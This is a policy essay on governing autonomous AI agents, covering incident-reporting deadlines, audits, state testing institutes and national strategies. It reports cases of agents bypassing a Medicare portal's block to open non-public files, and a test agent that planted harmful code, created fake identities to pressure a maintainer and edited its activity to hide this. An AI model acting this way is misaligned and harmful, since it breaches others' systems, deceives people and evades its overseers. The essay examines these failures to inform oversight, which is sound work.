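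The lower threshold would produce many more messages, some about intrusions the other side had not noticed. Each message would also reveal something about a company's models or security, and either government might suspect the other of using the channel to collect intelligence. The higher threshold would protect more secrets but leave out the early warnings. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

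A crisis line between governments helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff may be easier to keep open, because they can exchange log files without either government admitting fault. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that messages reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. Staff on both sides would need to practise this in advance, so that they know which official to wake and what evidence to show.

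## Incident reports, independent tests and the state's own expertise

A government can warn another country only about incidents it knows of, and AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to report one. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October 2026. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

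Automatic controls such as access limits and circuit breakers can stop an agent within seconds. Over the following days or months, people have to report what went wrong, find the cause, change the limits or monitors, and test whether the change works. If a fault causes one incident a week and this process takes 12 weeks, about 12 incidents will happen before the fault is corrected. Ministers can't act fast enough to stop an agent themselves, but they can set deadlines for the process, pay for testers and decide who sees the results.

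### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. A portal with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests. The agent found a way around the block and opened non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The government believes the agent did not obtain any personal information.

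The timeline combines dates from EconoTimes, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
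| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing what its models did during training | 54 |
| Early September | Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI has not yet formally told the government | About 80 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia passes the notice to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |
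| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 103 |
| October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, tells a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response was not good enough | |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations and accepts them all | 145 |

OpenAI took 54 days to learn what its agent had done and another 30 to tell the government. The cyber security centre heard five days after that. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), so the mailbox alone does not explain the five-day delay, although it included a weekend.

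A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 30 days. The 54 days were due to a monitoring problem, which OpenAI says it has since addressed. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had enabled OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery.

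Earlier detection might also have helped Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company about three weeks after the Medicare access. But OpenAI had other warnings in those weeks and let the tests continue.

### What Australia's review recommended

The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that the government withheld the findings for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

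Three of them, which Bot Mutiny quotes from the government's text, concern reporting and the behaviour of agents:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that disclose them.
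- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties. One option is an offence for a company whose model does harm and that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

None of these creates a duty, but when Albanese announced them he also promised a law and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, would have to report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not specified which models the duties would cover or when they would start. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

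Recommendations 4 and 8 may conflict, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss that nobody else noticed. Australia's cyber security law deals with a similar problem through "limited use" rules, under which officials generally cannot use a voluntary report to penalise the organisation that sent it, though they can still act on evidence they get elsewhere. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not include such protection for AI companies.

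The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. OpenAI itself is unlikely to face charges over Medicare. According to Head Topics, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the access was legal.

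### Reporting deadlines in other fields

Most existing deadlines are much shorter than the 30 days OpenAI took. The last column shows when each would have expired if it had run from the discovery on 11 August. None of these rules required OpenAI to notify the Australian government.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline after becoming aware | Would have expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian critical infrastructure law | The operator affected by a cyber incident | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours | 12 or 14 August |
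| EU cyber security law (NIS2) | Operators of important services | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | 12 and 14 August |
| EU aviation law | Airlines and other aviation organisations | 72 hours | 14 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developers | 72 hours | 14 August |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it voluntarily | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 16 August |
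| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 26 August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days for most serious incidents, 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | 26 August |

Under a 72-hour rule, Australia would have been told 57 days after the access instead of 84. That is a useful gain, but a deadline achieves little if the company discovers the incident late. NIS2 handles incomplete knowledge well by accepting a short warning first and requiring a final report about a month later.

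A deadline also doesn't apply to incidents outside the law's definition. California's law mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It probably doesn't cover an agent that copies health statistics without injuring anyone. Australia's recommendation would cover misaligned behaviour without requiring proof of harm, so a fault could be reported before it hurts anyone.

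Aviation has long collected reports of near misses. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the US aviation authorities that receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. In the EU, aviation organisations must analyse the safety risks they find and normally send the authority their final results within three months. An AI regulator would need a similar follow-up duty, because reports lead to changes in limits or monitors only if someone analyses them.

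Organisations can also miss a legal deadline for years. Services Australia sent the privacy regulator 165 data breach notices between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and 71% of them went out 50 or more days after the agency learned of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Australian law gives organisations 30 days to assess a suspected breach. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Many of these cases involved customers tricked into giving away their passwords, so they are not directly comparable with the portal incident. But at its usual pace, Services Australia would have taken longer than OpenAI did to send a notice.

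### What the UK institute's tests found

Incident reports describe behaviour after it has happened, while tests can reveal it before a model reaches the public. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents began acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but staff gave the agents internet access to download tools. Staff also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the full extent of what the models could do.

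| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The worst incident involved an agent that tried to slip harmful code into a piece of software that volunteers maintain in public, known as an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

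Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. This makes the number of affected runs hard to interpret, because one agent's misbehaviour could lead to another's.

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 21% of its runs. That rate would be alarming in ordinary use, but the public cannot get either model in the configuration the institute tested. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and the institute does not know how far they understood that those people were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

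The results therefore show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur elsewhere. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler likewise warns against reading the incident as evidence about ordinary use. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would still complete nine without incident about 39% of the time.

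The institute had also repeated some of the developers' mistakes. It had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also did not monitor the test live. The agents' activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring raised an alert only on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and published an account a week later.

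Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the day the UK institute published its account. The institute intends to have METR independently review its own incident. State and private testers need the same reporting duties as developers.

Testers also have to examine more than the final result. If the institute had recorded only whether each agent solved its task, it would have missed all 19 actions. After the Medicare incident, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that evaluations should focus on the methods agents use and not just on whether they achieve the task (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*).

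### Who gets to look inside a developer

Evaluators embedded in a company can see much more than outsiders who test a finished model. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could read OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, which no outside test would have revealed. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have to consider whether it will invite them back after a harsh report.

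A law can instead require developers to hire auditors, as in Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry. Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act shows how compulsory audits can work. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It also bars fees that depend on the result and prohibits the same firm from auditing a platform for more than ten years in a row.

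These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because the platform still chooses its own auditor. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but a developer could pick the most lenient one on the list. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor and charging the developer for the work.

A state body may still need developers' permission to test their models, even though it doesn't need their money. The UK institute could switch off the models' filters because the developers trusted it as a testing partner, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. The European Commission has that power over general-purpose models in the EU.

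| Arrangement | Who pays | What the outsiders see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Often donors, sometimes with free use of the company's models | Internal records and staff, as far as the company agrees | Nothing |
| Paid auditors | The developer | Whatever the law or contract specifies | Only what the law gives them a right to see. They can refuse to approve the company's practices |
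| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Models with filters switched off, by agreement | Nothing |
| European Commission | Taxpayers | Documents and the model itself | Information, access for evaluation and, if necessary, changes to the model or its withdrawal |

Australia proposes that the new regulator enforce the duties and the Australian AI Safety Institute assess the models. If Parliament agrees, the institute's staff would have legal access that their British counterparts lack, but they would need the skill to use it.

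### Money and staff

Published figures for the main state institutes are small and cover different periods and tasks:

- The UK AI Security Institute has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.
- The European Commission's AI Office has reported more than 125 staff, who also write guidance and enforce the AI Act.
- Canada gave its institute $50 million over five years in 2024, before the additional $50 million in the 2026 strategy.
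- Australia's National AI Plan provided A$29.9 million for its institute.
- The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

California-based AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That half is roughly 2,000 times the British institute's yearly budget. A state does not need to match this investment, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it has to compete for some of the same specialists.

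Supporters of state institutes argue that a government that cannot test models has to take developers' word for what the models can do. Australia's experience supports this. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian sites. He may well be right, but the transcripts belong to Anthropic, and the committee could not search them. In the Medicare case, by contrast, Services Australia could supply some evidence of its own, including that the agent had written files to its server.

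Australia's AI safety institute is still new. The government announced it in November 2025 and expected it to start work in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that the department responsible commissioned the independent Gradient Institute to write the safety institute's first publication, on risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact. Buying in expertise is sensible, but officials still need to know enough to ask for the right test and recognise a poor one. The review recommends that the safety institute consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?"

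A smaller country could instead rely on British test results, or share the work with other institutes. This would save money and scarce staff, but the results might not cover the systems the country cares about most. For example, a foreign institute has little reason to test how an agent behaves when an Australian health portal rejects its request.

Governments need expertise in their own systems and crisis plans as well as in AI models. In *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already promised to prepare for AI-related incidents and pointed to the national crisis management framework. The review recommends that the agencies responsible for national crisis plans report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover. It also recommends training agency staff in AI and reducing the number of government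 systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Having fewer such systems would also help against human attackers.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Where no specific AI law applies, a state can try to use older laws in court. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November, is the first by a state over the agents' attacks, according to CNA. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. California also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community.

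Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state also cites the agents' access to Australian government data in June.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the other remedies the state wants probably matter more. It is asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

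OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta argues that the extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

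A lawsuit can compel evidence that an embedded evaluator could only request. If the case goes ahead, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, though a settlement might keep much of this evidence from the public. The case could also take years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved. A court order would bind only OpenAI, although Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

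## What national strategies say now about fast, autonomous systems

California is suing OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than AI agents. A national strategy gives a government the chance to fill such gaps before the next incident. For systems that act at machine speed, it would need to answer five questions:

- Does it limit what AI systems may do without approval?
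- Does it require anyone to monitor them?
- Does it give someone the power to stop one?
- Does it require anyone to report incidents?
- Does it pay for the state's own expertise?

Governments' commitments on fast, autonomous systems vary widely in strength. A law binds the people it covers, and a directive binds the government departments it addresses. A later budget can take away the money for a funded commitment. A stated intention changes nothing until someone acts on it, and a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge.

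The table is current as of early December 2026. It leaves out the United Arab Emirates, whose plan sets a target of running half of government operations with agents but no rules for governing them.

| | Limits on autonomy | Monitoring | Power to stop a system | Incident reports | State expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Binding on federal departments, for high-impact decisions | No new duty | None proposed | Stated aim, no duty | Funded: $50 million for the safety institute |
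| United States | Binding on federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Binding on agencies; voluntary pledge by six companies | Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that breaks the rules; no new power over companies | State laws; federal review under way | Tests by voluntary agreement |
| United Kingdom | Stated principle that humans keep control | Stated intention | Stated intention, with nobody named | Bill: 24 hours for serious cyberattacks | Funded: a share of £500 million |
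| Australia | None announced | Intended law on managing serious risks | None announced | Intended law | Funded: A$29.9 million for the safety institute |
| China | Voluntary guidance | Law, mainly on illegal content | Law: regulators can suspend a public generative AI service | Law: one hour for serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure | A network of existing institutes |

Governments have found it easiest to pay for expertise. They have done least about who can stop a system.

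### Canada

Canada's 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, acknowledges that more people are using agents. The government writes that Canadians therefore need to know which systems are safe and what standards apply, and it mentions monitoring and incident reports as ways to tell them. But none of the actions it lists in that section requires anyone to monitor an agent or report an incident. The privacy and online safety laws it promises deal with matters such as personal data, deepfakes and safe conversations with chatbots, so they would do little about an agent that deletes a hospital's files.

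The strategy's firmest commitment is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. The strategy puts ten times as much, $500 million, into a regional programme that helps businesses adopt and sell AI, and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The institute can work with less money because one good test of a model can protect everyone who uses it. But if five times as many businesses use AI, more will go wrong, and the institute will learn of many of these problems only if someone is required to report them.

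A planned certification programme, Canada Trusted AI Certification, might limit agents more than the new laws do, depending on its criteria. These might require a supplier to show that a customer can cap an agent's actions and stop it within a minute, or they might require little more than a privacy policy. The government has a reason to want strict criteria, because it plans to give all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents". It can set conditions when it chooses the suppliers.

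The government promises a "human-in-the-loop" approach to "meaningful decisions and tasks" in its own services, but the strategy does not explain how to recognise a meaningful decision. If a benefits agency counted only final refusals as meaningful, an AI agent could decide by itself which of 10,000 applications an official sees first, and some families would wait months longer for their money.

Two other Canadian documents are more precise. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments and requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest of its four impact levels. The government's non-binding guide on agents recommends that a person confirm most changes an agent makes to a system.

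The strategy includes a commitment to adapt as technology changes, so ministers could add rules for agents without writing a new strategy. Michael Geist noted that ministers had no plans for AI-specific regulation when the strategy was launched.

### The United States before the accord

The United States sets out its AI policy in several documents. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that agencies prepare for cyber incidents involving AI and support research on controlling AI systems. The plan placed no duties on companies.

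The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, lists laws the administration wants Congress to pass. It recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to regulate AI. It also recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most advanced models. The framework does not mention agents, automatic stops or incident reports. Mondaq points out that none of it takes effect unless Congress enacts it.

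If Congress enacted the framework, developers might have fewer duties to report incidents than they have now. The framework would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and would stop states from regulating AI development. California and New York require AI developers to report incidents under state law, and Congress could remove those requirements without creating a national one.

States could still enforce their general laws against AI developers, which might allow California's suit against OpenAI. But the company could argue that a court order about how it tests its models regulates AI development.

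In June, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had raised concern about AI-driven cyberattacks, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), it asks some developers to give the government 30 days to review their most advanced models before release, but requires no licence or permit. Trump had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser, David Sacks, and others in the technology industry.

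The order also provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers cannot train a model to pass a secret test, but outsiders cannot judge its quality. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), says the reviews may also draw on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center already tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

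A review in the last 30 days before release would come too late for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the model that did most of the damage.

Federal agencies face firmer rules for the AI they use themselves. The Atlantic Council describes two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget as a more structured approach to AI adoption. Agencies must appoint chief AI officers to oversee their systems. For high-impact uses, the first memorandum, M-25-21, also requires ongoing monitoring, suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

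These rules show that the administration does not object to safeguards as such. Brookings calls the administration's approach "adoption-led governance", meaning that it has kept the safeguards but adjusted them to remove obstacles and speed up the use of AI. The Biden administration put more emphasis on safeguards than on rapid adoption.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. The definition could matter much more for safety than the new name. If Congress adopts one that covers only the most powerful models, a later law that relies on it might not apply to a simple agent with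 access to a bank's payment system.

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its commitments. Each company agrees to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed
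- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to tests like OpenAI's in July, which the June order's pre-release review does not cover. But it sets no deadlines for detecting an incident or stopping a model, and it does not call for companies to report incidents to the government. The reports it requires go to the company's own board.

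An audit could also miss the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI. The auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked as intended, but the staff who received its alert let the test continue. An auditor who tested only the tool might have approved it. Finding the weakness would have required checking how staff responded to alerts.

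She would also have to choose how to test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. If Google's auditor plants 1,000 simulated attacks and Meta's reads its written policies, both firms can announce that they have passed.

The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Competitors that coordinate in this way may break antitrust law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. If a government wrote the standards itself, the companies would avoid much of this risk.

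Crowell & Moring also point out that far more organisations deploy advanced models than train them. The accord describes what every company "training and deploying frontier models" should do, but only six have signed it, and a hospital that gives an agent control of its network has made no commitment under it.

Trump called the accord morally binding (iDNES.cz, 2026), but it creates no legal duty. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

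### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

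The Force's charter calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. This review is the closest federal policy has come to a general AI incident reporting system. The charter calls for ways to improve the government's response under its existing powers, though Clayton has said the group will also consider what Congress could do.

El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Clayton, a former SEC chair, sees finance as a model because its regulators developed risk models with the industry. But financial regulators can also impose penalties. The SEC penalized Knight Capital even though the firm had concluded that its controls met the rules.

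On 3 December, members of the task force met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

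The dates make the accord more useful, because journalists and members of Congress can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadlines are in an awkward order. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start without knowing what to measure. The board committees may meet on the day the standards are due, when there will be little compliance to review. The Force's report is due a day later, too soon to judge whether any of these measures has worked.

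The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). When the Force was announced in October, none of the material released gave it a role in enforcing the accord. By December the Force's members were discussing progress with the companies, but the White House has not announced a penalty for missing a date.

### Whether the American approach can work at machine speed

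Chuck Brooks, a cybersecurity analyst, criticised the March framework in a Forbes column of 8 May 2026, which Claw Times summarises. Brooks thinks the framework correctly identifies the stakes but does not solve the hardest problem, how to govern systems that act faster than any human can review. He describes traditional governance as "temporal and anthropocentric", designed for people who make decisions at human speed, and agentic AI as "perpetual and machine-centric".

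A yearly audit is a good example of what Brooks means. It rests on the assumption that little will go wrong before the next audit, but an agent that takes 60 actions an hour will take more than 500,000 in that time. The audit can still be worthwhile if it tests the automatic controls that check every action. If it examines only documents and a few past decisions, it will reveal little about how the agent behaves when no one is watching.

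The framework's defenders could reply that it was never meant to contain technical rules, and that existing regulators are better able to write them. Finance supports this argument. The SEC requires software to reject faulty orders before they reach the market, and it did not need a general AI law or a new agency to impose that rule. A health regulator might likewise know better than an AI regulator which hospital machines an agent must never switch off.

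But it is unclear which existing regulator would supervise an AI developer's internal tests, where the worst incidents of 2026 began. A single agent may also fall under several regulators. One that books a patient's transport, pays for it and updates her medical record could concern three, each with its own view of how quickly a person must be able to stop it.

Standards could help fill the gap. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and planned draft guidance to build on it. An agreed method for measuring how long it takes to stop an agent would help every regulator, but companies could ignore it until a regulator or customer insisted on it.

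The administration also argues from speed, meaning the speed of competition. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. Trump says strict oversight would weaken the United States against China, and the March framework warns that fifty sets of state rules would make American companies less competitive.

Self-regulation can also start quickly, an advantage its critics tend to overlook. The companies that signed the accord in September are due to have auditors 93 days later. Australia will not introduce its bill until 2027, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. Developers also know their own systems best and can improve a monitor overnight, while a detailed legal rule may be out of date before it applies.

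A company can also weaken a monitor overnight, and it has the strongest reason to do so when a rival is about to release a better model. If being second is as risky for a country as Clayton believes, it is risky for a company too, and each of the six could be tempted to cut back on controls that slow it down. A legal minimum for these controls would protect the more careful companies from their American rivals, but not from Chinese ones.

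Earlier pledges give little reason for confidence. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' systems. The models had become far more powerful by then, and nobody knows what would have happened without the commitments, but they were clearly not enough to prevent the break-ins.

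The signatories acknowledge in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and some industry leaders have asked for federal rules. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same measures. Trump has rejected federal regulation of AI, so the bill may be hard to enact while he is president.

### The United Kingdom

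On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposals.

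Burnham was mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. After discussing the risks with the institute and the heads of AI laboratories, he concluded that the world might be approaching this point, and that nobody could then be sure of understanding or controlling the resulting systems.

His principle is less clear when applied to agents already in use. If a hospital's software isolates an infected laptop at three in the morning, under limits the head of security set months before, she has arguably retained control. Under a stricter reading, she would have to approve each isolation, which would defeat the purpose of the software. A government that adopts the principle will have to choose between these readings.

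Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first of these comes closest to addressing machine speed, because it covers both noticing a fault and intervening. It would be much stronger with a time limit. OpenAI detected a problem on 19 July and intervened, but the first shutdown came five and a half hours after the alert.

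Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These are still stated intentions, and they depend on governments with very different views.

The American companies' accord suggests which parts might be easiest to agree on. It already includes outside evaluators, as Burnham's third guardrail does. It doesn't require the prompt incident reports he demands, so the United States may resist those more strongly. The Super Intelligence Force's review of incident reporting could change the American position, but its report is not due until February.

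At home, the government's latest Budget provided £500 million for its plans, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. The £500 million must cover tests of advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the statement gives no breakdown. If the AI Security Institute received a tenth of it, £50 million, that would equal most of its annual budget, last published as about £66 million.

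The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the part closest to becoming binding. It would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it would extend cyber security rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The reporting duty would help when an agent attacks a British hospital and the hospital notices. It would not fall on the agent's developer, which may be the only party that knows an agent was responsible.

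The government has not decided whether the bill should cover its own services. It will propose an amendment committing it to review the question, days after an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The new law might therefore require a water company to report a serious attack within a day, but not the department that pays the country's pensions. Burnham has separately ordered an investigation of the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences.

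The Cabinet committee could help settle such questions, because it brings ministers together under the person best able to overrule them. It would be little use during an attack that lasts minutes, so its value for fast systems will depend on whether it decides in advance who may disconnect a government service and what evidence they need. So far the government has described the committee's task only in general terms, as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely.

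### Australia

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. It did not adopt the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that the government had earlier considered. The plan included preparation for AI-related crises and A$29.9 million for a safety institute.

The Medicare incident changed the Australian government's position within a year. The government accepted a review's 18 recommendations and then promised a law with binding duties, including a duty to report incidents. If parliament passes the law, Australia will have binding answers to more of the five questions than its strategy gave.

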